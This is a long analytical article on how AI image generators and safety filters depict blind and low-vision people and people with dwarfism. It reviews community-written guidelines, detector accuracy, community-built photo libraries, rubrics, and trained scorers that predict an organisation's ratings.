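A dash means that the three specialists agreed on every image, almost certainly because none of them saw that harm in the sample. Kappa can't be calculated in that case. So the figure of 0.97 for dwarfism comes from only two harms, and the sample doesn't show whether the specialists would agree about fantasy characters or entertainers.

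The specialists also disagreed about the reasons more than one would expect from the figure of 0.97. In 4% of comparisons, two specialists differed on whether anyone in the picture had dwarfism, but they differed on whether it was unsafe in only 1.3%. In the other cases where they differed about dwarfism, both rejected the picture, one because nobody in it had dwarfism and the other because an adult with dwarfism looked like a child. A filter blocks the picture either way, but a developer repairing the generator would need to know which fault to fix.

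The zero for walking sticks has a different cause. The specialists agreed on 96% of the images, but the paper's other statistics imply that one of them marked this harm in six pictures and the other two never marked it. That specialist may have been stricter or noticed something the others missed. Most of the images were labeled by only one specialist, so whether a picture of a blind person with a wooden stick counted as harmful could depend on who labeled it.

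By these labels, 32.2% of the images for the blind and low-vision community and 37.5% of those for the dwarfism community broke the guidelines. Two existing safety detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, had passed all 2,400 images. The detectors may have worked as intended, since their makers designed them to find things like violence, hatred and sexual content, not a badly held cane. But a company using such a detector can report a clean result while about a third of the images contain faults that specialists in the field would reject.

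The three cooks show how the two sets of rules differ. The cook in the blindfold breaks the rule on eye coverings, and the cook feeling the raised dots breaks none. The cook with no sign of blindness also passes, because the guidelines don't require blindness to be visible. Under the other set, a cook with no sign of dwarfism would fail, as would a picture of an empty kitchen. The difference is defensible, since dwarfism usually shows and blindness often doesn't. But rejecting an empty kitchen makes sense only when the user has asked for a person with dwarfism. A system therefore has to work out from the prompt which community the request concerns before it applies these rules, or it will also reject landscapes and other pictures that were never meant to include a person.

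### Whether software can apply the rules

Five specialists can't check billions of images, so Xu and colleagues tested whether AI models could apply the guidelines. They measured success by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged images that are harmful) and *recall* (the share of harmful images that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the older OpenAI model GPT-4o received only the guidelines for blindness, just over half of the images it flagged were harmful (precision 0.54), and it missed three-quarters of the harmful images (recall 0.25). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect.

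The team then tried three ways to improve the results. They showed models a few labelled examples with reasons. They replaced the guidelines with yes-or-no questions and marked an image unsafe if any answer was wrong. They also trained small models on 90 labelled images for blindness and 40 for dwarfism. The table gives the best F1 from each method, with some reference points.

| Method | Blind or low-vision people | People with dwarfism |
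|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Flagging every image | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Safety detectors given the guidelines | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| General models given the guidelines | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Guidelines plus examples | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Small models after training | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| One specialist judged against another | 0.77 | 0.98 |

A model that flags every image has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of harmful images, which is enough for the scores of 0.49 and 0.55 in the second row. Gemma 3 4B flagged every image when it answered the questions. GPT-4o-mini also scored 0.49 on blindness, which the paper describes as the best result for this method, but its recall was 0.99 and its precision 0.32, so it must have flagged nearly every image. The trained models scored 0.48, which is no better than flagging everything.

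GPT-4o's score of 0.50 with examples is almost the same, but it filters very differently. In 1,000 pictures with about 320 harmful ones, it would catch roughly 147, miss 173 and wrongly block 120. That is a poor filter, but a developer could use it to choose pictures for people to review, whereas a filter that blocks everything is useless.

For dwarfism, the questions clearly improved results. GPT-4o reached a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.66. But in a set of 1,000 pictures, 375 of them harmful, these figures imply that it would wrongly block about 180 of the 625 good ones, or nearly three in ten. Someone who asked for a picture of an accountant with dwarfism would face far more unexplained refusals than someone who asked for any other accountant, so the filter would still make people with dwarfism less visible, even though its motive would be better than that of TikTok's category.

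Part of the trouble is that one wrong answer is enough to reject a picture. One list for dwarfism had twelve questions. If a model answered each correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would accept only 0.97¹², or about 69%, of the good pictures. A longer list covers more harms but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

GPT-5 scored almost zero when it had only the guidelines, but 0.42 and 0.76 when it answered questions. So it could detect many of the faults, but it apparently didn't classify them as making a picture "unsafe", the word in its instructions. Companies have trained models to associate that word with violence and abuse. Asking a specific question, such as whether the cook is wearing a blindfold, avoids this problem. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

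Xu and colleagues compare their results with an F1 of about 0.9 for the best detectors of ordinary toxic images. That standard is too high for the blindness rules. When the team scored one specialist's labels against another's, F1 was only 0.77, and software's labels can't be expected to match the specialists' more closely than the specialists' match each other. More training data doesn't seem to solve this. With 600 training examples, F1 rose above 0.8 for dwarfism but hardly changed for blindness. Clearer rules might help more than additional labels.

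Rules will also change as generators improve and communities revise their views. To simulate this, the researchers trained models on the full guidelines, then deleted one harm. The models still flagged some pictures for the deleted harm, and their F1 scores for the other harms shifted by 16% to 23% on average, depending on the model. Adding a harm after training shifted the scores for the others by 18% to 29%. A company that relies on a trained filter may have to retrain it every time an organisation asks for a change. A company that uses a list of questions can edit the list instead, though someone should then test the new version.

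### A performer and a pair of dark glasses

Even a detector that applied the guidelines perfectly would reject some accurate pictures. For example, one rule bars images that show people with dwarfism in costume or taking part in "entertainment for non-disabled people". Its examples are wrestling, leprechauns, Santa's elves and dwarf tossing. The rule is clearly meant to stop generators from ridiculing people with dwarfism, as when an office worker is turned into an elf.

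Suppose an actor with dwarfism wants a poster for a production of *King Lear* in which she plays the king. She wears a costume, and most of her audience isn't disabled, so the poster breaks the rule on both counts. A specialist who read the rule generously would decide that its examples concern ridicule and allow the poster. A model may reject it. When GPT-4o-mini turned the guidelines into questions, this rule became whether the picture showed people with dwarfism "dressing up in costumes for entertainment". The question omits non-disabled audiences and the examples that show what the rule is for. A model using it would reject the actor's poster, but might allow a picture of a demeaning wrestling match in which nobody wore a costume.

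The rule would work better if it took the user's prompt into account. If the user asked for an office worker, an elf costume is the generator's mistake and the system should reject the image, but if the user asked for an actor playing Lear, a costume is correct. Checking the prompt doesn't settle every case, because a user can also ask for dwarf tossing, and a wrestler with dwarfism may want a poster of her own match. It does separate what the generator adds from what the user requests, and company policies already cover users who set out to demean people. One more sentence in the rule could exempt actors, musicians and other performers at work. The study gives little idea of how often the rule would go wrong, because its prompts described everyday scenes and the specialists found no entertainers in their shared sample.

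The guidelines don't mention dark glasses, but they forbid blindfolds, VR headsets and "other out of context eye covering", with an exception for blindfolds in sport. The background notes add that blind people don't wear "gadgets on their eyes". Some people with low vision wear dark glasses because bright light hurts, and some blind people wear them because they like them. One labeller might accept dark glasses everywhere, while another might accept them on a sunny street but reject them as out of context in a kitchen, although strong kitchen lights can be just as uncomfortable.

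A rule permitting dark glasses would protect people who wear them, but it would also let a generator put them on every blind person it draws. A filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect that stereotype, so the developer should permit the glasses in the filter and count them in an audit. If 90 of 100 generated pictures of blind people show dark glasses, the developer should retrain the generator rather than block any of those pictures.

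Other lines in the guidelines have the same weakness. Some people with low vision wear electronic magnifiers over their eyes that look much like VR headsets. The notes describe blind people's eyes as typical-looking, though sometimes shut or unfocused, but some blind people have clouded or visibly damaged eyes. A labeller who strictly enforced the ban on "deformed" eyes could reject an accurate portrait of someone with such eyes.

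The written rule for dwarfism covers adults shown "in babies clothes, seated, or being attended to like a baby", and GPT-4o-mini kept the word "seated" when it turned the rule into a question. The rule presumably refers to sitting like a baby, but a literal reader would reject an image of an adult with dwarfism sitting at a desk. Another question treats schools as children's places, so an image of a teacher with dwarfism in her classroom might fail.

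Anyone can find these mistakes by reading the rules, which is an advantage over a score. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives a model a short description of a community and asks for a number from 1 to 5, with no list of faults, so badly worded rules can't cause errors. But an actor whose poster received a 1 couldn't tell whether the costume, her face or the lighting caused the low score.

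### Sparing people the pictures

Xu and colleagues deliberately had specialists, rather than community members, look at the harmful images. They cite warnings from research that viewing hostile or degrading AI output can harm people's mental health, and that asking marginalised people to do it can amount to exploitation. Community members instead wrote prompts, described how they wanted to appear and checked the finished guidelines. Xu and colleagues call this division of work an ethical safeguard, not a way of excluding anyone.

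The concern is reasonable. If the five specialists shared the work equally, each looked at about 480 images, of which nearly 170 broke the rules. Someone with dwarfism doing the same job would have spent hours looking at people like themselves drawn as toddlers or replaced by somebody taller. A non-disabled specialist may also find these images unpleasant, but the images don't misrepresent people like them.

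Still, the argument resembles TikTok's, because in both cases someone decided for disabled people that they needed protection, and the protection reduced their part in what happened next. Raul Krauthausen, a German disability activist, told netzpolitik.org that disabled people "are not all the same" and that some cope better than others, just like anyone else. Adults can judge whether to take an unpleasant job if they know what it involves, receive fair pay and can stop at any time. Phutane and colleagues found 130 disabled people willing to rate comments that were mostly ableist. Many disabled people already see bad depictions whenever they use a generator.

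This process differed from TikTok's in important ways. The specialists had worked with the communities for years, two organisations could change the rules before anyone applied them, and the researchers published the result. They also acknowledge that they haven't settled who should have authority to add or change a rule.

But checking a list of rules gives an organisation only limited influence over what is rejected. Almost everyone will agree that a generator shouldn't make adults look like children, but people disagree about whether a particular round face or pair of dungarees does that, and the specialists made all of those decisions. Their agreement on this harm was low (a kappa of 0.22), so they didn't share a standard that the organisations could have approved. The paper also doesn't report what the organisations changed, so readers can't tell how much of the final wording is theirs.

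Community members could make some of these decisions without looking at all 2,400 pictures. The specialists could review the pictures first and set aside those they disagreed about, along with a random sample of those they passed and those they rejected. Paid volunteers from the community could then judge perhaps 100 of these, after a warning and with no obligation to finish. If the volunteers mostly agreed with the specialists, the specialists could reasonably label the rest. If they didn't, the disagreements would show which rules to rewrite. The sample of passed pictures matters most because it can reveal faults the specialists didn't recognise.

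## How three disability organisations defined a good depiction

The organisations that checked the specialists' rules could only amend a list of faults that others had drafted. Thieme and colleagues instead asked three disability organisations to start with photographs they liked, explain each choice and build a collection of about 400, called a Community Library. Such a library gives developers examples of good depictions but doesn't tell them which pictures to reject.

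### Ten photographs to start with

Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports over 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenyan schools and colleges. The Short Stature Society of Kenya has more than 600 members, and Little People of America (LPA), an organisation for people with dwarfism, has more than 7,500. Each organisation signed a contract that paid for its time, and its project lead worked on the library three days a week for three months.

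The leads of the two dwarfism organisations described themselves as part of the community they represented. Thieme and colleagues give the age and job of the blindness organisation's lead but don't say whether he has a vision impairment. He tests and improves assistive technology, which may help explain why devices feature so heavily in his choices.

The researchers first tested questions about community values on their colleagues. The answers were abstract, and a word like "independence" doesn't specify what an image should show. So each lead picked 10 to 12 photographs and answered three questions about each one: why they had chosen it, what made it a good representation, and what they wanted other people to understand from it.

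One of the blindness organisation's photographs showed two smiling girls in school uniform, each using a digital Braille device, in front of shelves of bulky Braille books. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, many people in Kenya think educating young blind people is unimportant, because few will find jobs. The organisation's lead wanted pictures that contradicted this by showing someone learning with working technology, and he said that "your hands should be on the device".

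He struggled to find any picture of a blind person online that didn't rely on stereotypes. The pictures typically showed a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. Plenty of blind men look like that, but other blind people, including those he works with, were rarely shown.

LPA's lead raised a harder case, which she called "separation staring", where people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI might instead show a future in which people with dwarfism were better integrated. She was open to that, but said she would still feel validated if some generated pictures included the staring, because it is true to life and part of her community's history.

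A filter designed to remove demeaning pictures might well block a picture of a crowd gawking at a woman with dwarfism, and a cautious policy team might agree with that decision. LPA's lead would keep some of these pictures because they accurately show how the crowd behaves. She didn't want every picture to look like that, so the proportion matters, as it does with dark glasses.

### What the organisations chose to show

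The leads then arranged their choices as a mock magazine, with a cover and five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. The limited space made them decide what mattered most. The blindness organisation kept education, assistive technology and social inclusion, but replaced its early themes of empowerment and independence with sport and professional work.

All three organisations included people at work, but they emphasised different kinds of jobs. LPA wanted people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs, including from home. The Short Stature Society wanted leaders, such as a politician, alongside bartenders and tea pickers. The blindness organisation chose a blind DJ and a photographer with a vision impairment to show that creative jobs are open to blind people.

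The two dwarfism organisations also differed in their main priorities. LPA emphasised family, celebration and friendship, while the Kenyan organisation emphasised education as a way to participate more fully in life. A developer who combined their choices into a single standard for "dwarfism" would lose that difference, and LPA's choices could easily dominate because it has many more members.

The magazine also made the leads think about how strangers would read a picture. LPA's lead worried that a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage might suggest people being exploited for others' amusement. She re-cropped it to include the audience, who she knew were members of the community. The specialists' rule against "entertainment for non-disabled people" also depends on who is watching, but a generated picture that a model has to check often doesn't show the audience.

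### Whom the leads consulted

Each lead then took the draft themes to other people in the community.

| Organisation | Whom the lead consulted | Who was missing | Change to the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | 16 younger adults from Nairobi, all in formal employment, at a full-day workshop | Rural members, younger children and students | High |
| Short Stature Society of Kenya | 57 people aged 21 to 61, mostly women, in individual and group interviews | Elderly members | Medium |
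| Little People of America | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | The LGBTQ sub-community, the inclusion director and the young adults coordinator | Low |

LPA's lead consulted only people who held a position in the organisation, and her themes changed the least. Three cases are too few to show that one caused the other, but board members are probably less likely than ordinary members to surprise the person who works for them.

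Some members feared that people would use the images for bullying, or that their own faces would be recognisable in generated pictures. The company's researchers supplied webinars, slides and a growing list of answers to such concerns. This material helped the leads explain the project, but it also meant that members learned about the risks partly from what the researchers had written.

At the workshop in Kenya, some urban participants worried that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving those pictures out would exclude rural people, none of whom took part. The lead proposed asking rural people and, if the tension remained, holding another workshop to find a compromise.

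He then travelled to rural areas and met farmers with vision impairments. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm, but quite the opposite," he said. He added farming to the library. His organisation works with schools, and he is closest to its professional, technically minded members, which may explain why he had missed the farmers. If he had stopped after the workshop, the library would probably have had no farming theme, and a developer might later have treated a picture of a blind farmer as a stereotype to remove.

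### Filling the library

The researchers suggested a library of about 400 photographs in five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 photographs. The leads gathered pictures from members and archives and arranged for new ones. The method affected how many people the pictures showed, as members of the two dwarfism organisations mostly donated portraits of one person, while the blindness organisation's visits produced more pictures of groups.

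The blindness organisation's lead asked members whether the owner of a group photograph could consent on behalf of everyone in it. Together they decided to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask permission from family and other people they knew. For classroom pictures, the lead worked with schools and got approval from guardians. LPA's lead avoided needing guardians' approval by asking adults with dwarfism to donate photographs from their own childhoods, though such pictures may show the clothes and equipment of 20 years ago.

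For each photograph, the lead wrote down why it was a good representation, checked a text prompt based on that reason, and drew labelled boxes around the important people, animals and objects. At first the leads weren't sure what information an AI model needed, and they marked things like a wall clock. The researchers then limited them to five boxes per picture and asked them to label only things that mattered to the community. The labels improved but were still uneven. Some pictures had a label for a footstool and others didn't, although someone of short stature may need one to reach the blackboard.

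LPA's lead made her own template for recording each person's age, gender, race or culture, type of dwarfism and activity. Members who donated photographs had asked her who would decide how to describe them. "We are very used to things being decided for us," she said. She could answer that she would decide, on the community's behalf.

In a closing survey, all three organisations rated their satisfaction with the library at 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of quality because the leads were assessing their own work for a partner that had paid for their time. The gaps they listed are more useful. The Short Stature Society wanted better image quality and more children and elderly people, the blindness organisation wanted more families and groups, and LPA wanted rarer types of dwarfism. There are about 400 types, so the library would have one picture of each if it covered them equally.

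The blindness organisation also found few pictures for some themes, with only 7 for the digital economy and 13 for farming. Farming was added late and pictures of it were hard to find, so a developer who measured importance by the number of photographs would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

### What stayed with Microsoft

The researchers made several decisions before the organisations did. They all worked at Microsoft in Western countries, and three had lived experience of disability. They found the organisations through Microsoft's contacts, with help from an international charity. They chose blindness and dwarfism because two disability experts had found more faults in pictures of these groups than of others when reviewing pictures from 662 prompts covering about ten kinds of disability. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but, like the large audits, it favours visible disabilities.

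The researchers chose the 400-picture structure to suit the training and testing of models, which can go wrong if one theme has far more examples than another. But a community's themes differ in size. A graduation needs only a few pictures, while work covers many jobs and places. The researchers allowed exceptions, and LPA used three themes with 23 to 46 pictures in each sub-theme. They also acknowledge that their structures influenced how the organisations defined themselves.

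The researchers asked the leads only for good pictures and avoided showing them the worst generated ones, for the same reasons that Xu and colleagues gave the harmful images to specialists. The leads still brought up stereotypes, usually to explain what a photograph was meant to contradict. Thieme and colleagues conclude that people should be able to choose when they deal with negative material.

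A developer who has only good examples must still guess what to reject. The photograph of the two girls doesn't show whether it would still be a good depiction if they weren't smiling, or if only one had a device. The lead's written reason helps because it mentions girls' education and digital Braille, but it doesn't define when a depiction becomes unacceptable. Thieme and colleagues also recognise that leads who knew more about each generator's typical errors could have chosen photographs to correct them.

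GPT-4o drafted a prompt for each photograph from the picture and the lead's stated reason. The lead could edit the draft, but the final wording sometimes departed from that reason. The blindness organisation's lead wrote that a shop owner with a vision impairment was "working in collaboration with a sighted assistant" and needed minimal support. In the final prompt, she arranges her products "with the help of a sighted assistant", which makes her sound less in charge of her shop. The difference may not have bothered the lead, whose own label for the assistant also mentions helping.

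The prompts also contain a lot of promotional language. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* prints 30 library prompts as samples, and nine include the word "showcasing", as in "showcasing independence". GPT-4o probably supplied much of this language. The leads did want to convey independence and skill, but a generator may respond by drawing the inspiring hero that disabled people have long complained about. Another sample, from the Short Stature Society, describes a man with his arms around his two children and doesn't mention anyone's height. Given only that sentence, a generator would probably draw a man of average height.

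The project later used these prompts to make the pictures the leads rated, so an error in a prompt could affect the ratings too. A lead with 400 drafts to check will probably accept many that are merely adequate. It might be safer to use the lead's own sentence as the prompt and add only the details a generator needs.

### Turning a conversation into a rubric

Written criteria can cover what photographs leave out. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed such criteria with ten blind and low-vision people in Britain for *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Most of the team were at Microsoft, and three had worked on the libraries. They also ran workshops in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, India, about objects such as saris, drums and racing boats.

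The British participants attended one-hour online workshops and received £75. They discussed a guide cane, which the user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes by touch. For each object, the researchers presented ten generated or real pictures, with descriptions for people who couldn't see them. Participants discussed whether each picture could represent the object to the public, then listed what mattered most. The researchers turned the discussion into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them.

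The rubric for a guide cane has seven criteria. For example, the cane must have white sections and a tip, and it mustn't be a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so a picture of one leaves out what is distinctive about blind people's equipment. The specialists who wrote Xu and colleagues' guidelines also objected to walking sticks but couldn't agree on which pictures broke the rule, and an explanation like this might have helped them agree.

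To see what the participants had added, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write rubrics without their input. Its rubric for the notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Notetakers can have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but participants wanted pictures to show braille, partly because it supports their case for public spending on accessible technology. No expert could have worked out this preference from the device alone. A picture with an ordinary keyboard is accurate, so someone who rejects it is enforcing a preference and should say so.

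The researchers dropped any criterion on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. Because the criteria are reasons to reject pictures, dropping this one means that pictures are no longer rejected for showing the tape, even though some participants objected to it. That may be the right default, but it isn't neutral. Johnson and colleagues warn that leaving out disputed points can reproduce the dominant view. Across the three communities, participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures.

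The finished rubric can still produce errors when someone applies it literally. One criterion forbids "decorative striped patterns", to exclude canes that look like sweets. In Britain, red bands on a white cane show that the user is deaf as well as blind. A model without this information could reject an accurate picture of a deafblind person's cane, and ten participants may not include anyone who would notice the mistake.

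Johnson and colleagues tested the rubrics on 50 pictures of each object from five generators, including DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-1. A researcher who had run the workshops accepted 40% of the guide canes and 8% of the notetakers. GPT-4o, applying the same criteria, accepted 44% and 20%. It was good at checking whether a cane was white, but its answers on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement matched the researcher's only 39% of the time, less often than random yes-or-no answers would. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test each criterion separately, because this failure was not visible in the overall agreement rate of 82% for the notetaker.

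The rubric and the library can also lead to opposite decisions about the same picture. The Kenyan blindness organisation's lead would think highly of a picture of a learner using a device with her hands correctly placed, among sighted classmates in a recognisably Kenyan classroom, even if the device was imperfect. Under the notetaker rubric, one serious mistake in the device is enough to fail the picture. The rubric suits a catalogue of equipment, where the device is the subject. For an article about inclusive schools, the lead's judgment seems better, because a perfect notetaker on an empty desk would not show inclusion.

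### A manufacturer's version

The Community Library has since spread beyond disability organisations. Ottobock, a German manufacturer of prostheses, used Microsoft's software to build two libraries, one for upper limbs and one for lower limbs, each with up to 400 images and videos. In July 2026, Ottobock (2026) announced the public release of both libraries under the name Dear AI. The company hoped to correct the faults listed in its *Human reality, not cyborg clichés*, such as cyborgs and anatomically incorrect bodies.

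According to Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing*, people with limb loss and limb difference chose the themes and pictures, described what each picture showed and why it mattered, and decided what to leave out. Microsoft's *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* reports that they worked in two teams, one for each library. This division makes sense because someone who has lost a hand doesn't necessarily know how a prosthetic knee bends.

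Martin Böhm, an Ottobock executive, says in Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* that the community decides what counts as good and that "this editorial authority remains with them". The partners' own accounts are promotional, so they are weaker evidence than a study that lists who was missing from each consultation.

Ottobock describes the contributors as its "global amputee ambassador community", and a company normally chooses its own ambassadors. LPA's members, by contrast, join by paying a subscription, and volunteers manage the organisation. Ottobock's contributors may have judged every picture independently, but they were unlikely to include people who disliked the company or its products.

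Ottobock sells prostheses and knows a great deal about how they work. All three library pictures described on its campaign page show someone wearing one: a father making dinner, a woman climbing a mountain and a man working in a field. Many people with limb differences don't wear a prosthesis, or wear one only for certain tasks. If the libraries contain few pictures of people without one, a generator trained on the data could learn to add a prosthesis whenever someone asks for a person with one arm. The libraries are public, so a developer can count those pictures before using the data.

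### Who controls the photographs

Microsoft describes the libraries as "owned and managed by the communities themselves". The disability organisations publish their libraries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and each sets its own licence and conditions for access. But the contract with the researchers required each organisation to make its library open, so none could keep its library private without breaking the agreement.

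LPA forbids people to use its pictures for medical research or treatments, or in entertainment that perpetuates negative stereotypes of dwarfism, such as wrestling or costumed characters. It adds that its members "do not wish to be altered or changed". These limits reflect a reasonable fear that someone might train a system to detect dwarfism or promote treatments for it, using photographs donated for better representation.

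The licence may not support those limits as well as LPA hopes. LPA says its Creative Commons "no derivatives" licence doesn't permit the forbidden uses. The standard text of that licence lets anyone share unaltered copies for any purpose and forbids sharing altered ones. It has no special rule for medicine or entertainment, so LPA's ban probably depends on the separate conditions that people accept before downloading. It is also unsettled whether a model trained on a photograph counts as an altered copy. An organisation that wants to forbid particular uses needs a licence written for that purpose.

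Ottobock, a manufacturer, sets the terms for the Dear AI libraries together with the community. Anyone may use the data for free after registering and agreeing to use it responsibly. Registration records who downloaded the photographs, which is useful if misuse comes to light, but it doesn't show what they did with the files. Developers rarely have to disclose which pictures they used to train a model.

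An organisation also cannot easily reverse its decision. Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft, argues in the same article as Böhm that people should be able to change their minds after they have shared their data. An organisation can delete a photograph from Hugging Face, but copies remain on other people's computers, and removing one picture's influence from a trained model is difficult. This matters most for the children in the libraries, whose guardians agreed for them and who may feel differently at 18.

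Developers don't have to use the libraries. According to Microsoft, training and testing an AI system typically takes thousands of examples, far more than one library contains. Thieme and colleagues think small, carefully made collections could help adjust an existing model, but they leave the question of how to future work. Until a developer agrees to train or test a generator with its library, an organisation can control who downloads its photographs but has no say in which pictures the generator rejects.

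## From one representative's ratings to an automatic filter

A Community Library shows what an organisation likes, but a developer who wants to reject pictures automatically also needs to know what the organisation dislikes. The leads who had built the three libraries therefore rated generated pictures, and researchers trained a separate model, called a Community Scorer, on each lead's ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, published in November 2026, tests how well each scorer predicts its lead's ratings and whether the predictions are good enough to filter pictures.

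### Three hundred ratings and a small model

For each community, the researchers drew 100 prompts from the library, five from each of about 20 sub-themes. They gave every prompt to GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Disability specialists removed the most offensive results, which left about 300 pictures. The lead saw each picture next to its prompt, rated it from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), and could add a comment.

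The researchers then trained Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It has 4.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave it a short description of the community and told it to answer with a single number from 1 to 5. They used about 70% of the ratings to adjust the model and the rest to choose which version from the training run to keep. Training each scorer on one graphics processor took between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, so a scorer requires little beyond the lead's time.

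To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for the blind and low-vision community, such as "A blind person cooking", and another 40 that the two dwarfism communities shared. The same three generators made the pictures, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of them per community. The new prompts deliberately covered themes from the libraries, so the test shows whether a scorer can apply a lead's standards to new requests, but not how well it works on unfamiliar subjects.

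The new prompts were much shorter than the library ones, which changed what the leads had to judge. The full library prompt for the blind shop owner set the scene in Kenya, but "A blind person cooking" did not specify a location, so the Kenyan lead had to decide for himself whether a blind cook in an American-looking kitchen represented his community. Another test prompt specified a blind person with "a walking stick and a guide dog". The specialists' guidelines count a walking stick used to find the way as a harm, so a generator could lose marks for following that prompt.

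### Why the leads rated pictures one at a time

Most preference data come from comparing pairs, and the researchers tried this first. The leads found many comparisons too difficult. One picture might make an adult with dwarfism look like a child, while the other left dwarfism out. The leads thought both were equally poor and couldn't consistently say which was worse. They also struggled when a picture was good in one way and bad in another, such as a convincing local market with a badly drawn assistive device.

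A "tie" button, like the one Pick-a-Pic's voters had, would deal with the first problem. But a tie between two terrible pictures looks the same in the data as a tie between two excellent ones. Pairwise scores only rank pictures, and a filter has to identify the unacceptable ones. That is probably a better reason for using ratings than the leads' difficulty with pairs. Ratings don't solve the second problem, because a picture with a lovely market and a useless device might get the same 3 as a picture that is mediocre throughout.

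Saving the leads work is a weaker reason. Three pictures per prompt make three pairs, so comparing every pair within 100 prompts takes 300 judgments, as many as rating every picture once. Researchers also disagree about which task is easier. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) recommends comparing pairs as simpler and faster for people who aren't experts, while *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes ratings as potentially cheaper and easier to give.

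A known weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently, and one person may use it differently on another day. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs, with five experts for each of three types of painting. On a scale where 1 means that all the experts ranked the paintings identically, their agreement was 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with ratings. Pairs also did better when both methods used the same number of judgments.

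But the pairs alone couldn't show how good a painting was on the experts' scale from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the pairs and set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. A disability organisation could do something similar by having the lead rate every picture, then compare a few that fall close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The order of the best pictures hardly matters for a filter, though it would matter to a developer who wanted to train a generator on the scores.

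The experts were judging brushwork and composition, and none had to weigh a picture that infantilises a person against one that erases a disability. Rating pictures singly and comparing them in pairs may also draw people's attention to different things. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored a language model's answers one at a time and also compared them in pairs. The two sets of judgements were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, which the paper attributes to annotators looking for different qualities in each task. So when pairs and ratings disagree about a picture, the ratings are not necessarily at fault.

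The researchers also decided against separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, respect and image quality. The leads had trouble judging representation on its own when a picture was badly made, and a list of categories would have let the researchers decide what counted. With a single score, the lead decides what counts, but the score doesn't show why they chose it. In one example from Thieme and colleagues, the Kenyan lead rated a generated picture of a person of short stature at a blackboard "bad". She liked how the picture showed the blackboard, but she thought the person looked like a child in uniform and the stool was unsafe because it lacked the second step that stops people from falling.

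All of that became a score of 2, and the training examples leave out the comments. The leads also gave lower scores when a picture didn't match part of its prompt, for instance when nothing showed that the person was a teacher. A low score can therefore mean that a picture depicts disability badly, or only that it doesn't match its prompt.

### How closely the scorers match the leads

The paper measures the match with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings of the same pictures. It takes every possible pair of pictures and checks whether the lead and the scorer put them in the same order:

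tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a lead gives four pictures 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the scorer gives them 2, 1, 4 and 5. Four pictures make six pairs. The scorer reverses the order of the first two pictures but matches the lead's order on the other five pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no overall relationship, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

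The table gives the results on the new prompts. The first five methods are existing measures that anyone can use without collecting ratings.

| Method | Blind or low vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and text) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| VQ² (answers to questions about the picture) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
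| Human Preference Score v2 (general appeal) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (match to the prompt, judged by a language model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Community Scorer** | **0.22** | **0.35** | **0.50** |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean that the scorer put 75% of pairs in the lead's order, where guessing would get 50%. The other two Community Scorers would get about 68% and 61%. Human Preference Score v2 would get 57%, 51% and 59%, so for the Kenyan short-stature community it was barely better than tossing a coin. (On a five-point scale many pictures do tie, so these percentages are only a guide.)

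In all three communities, about 210 ratings from one lead produced better predictions than Human Preference Score v2, which was built on nearly 800,000 choices by contractors. Some of that advantage may come from the training pictures. The Community Scorers trained on pictures from the same three generators that produced the test pictures, while Wu and colleagues trained their scorer on photographs and on pictures from four generators from about 2022, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that knowing a community matters more than the amount of data.

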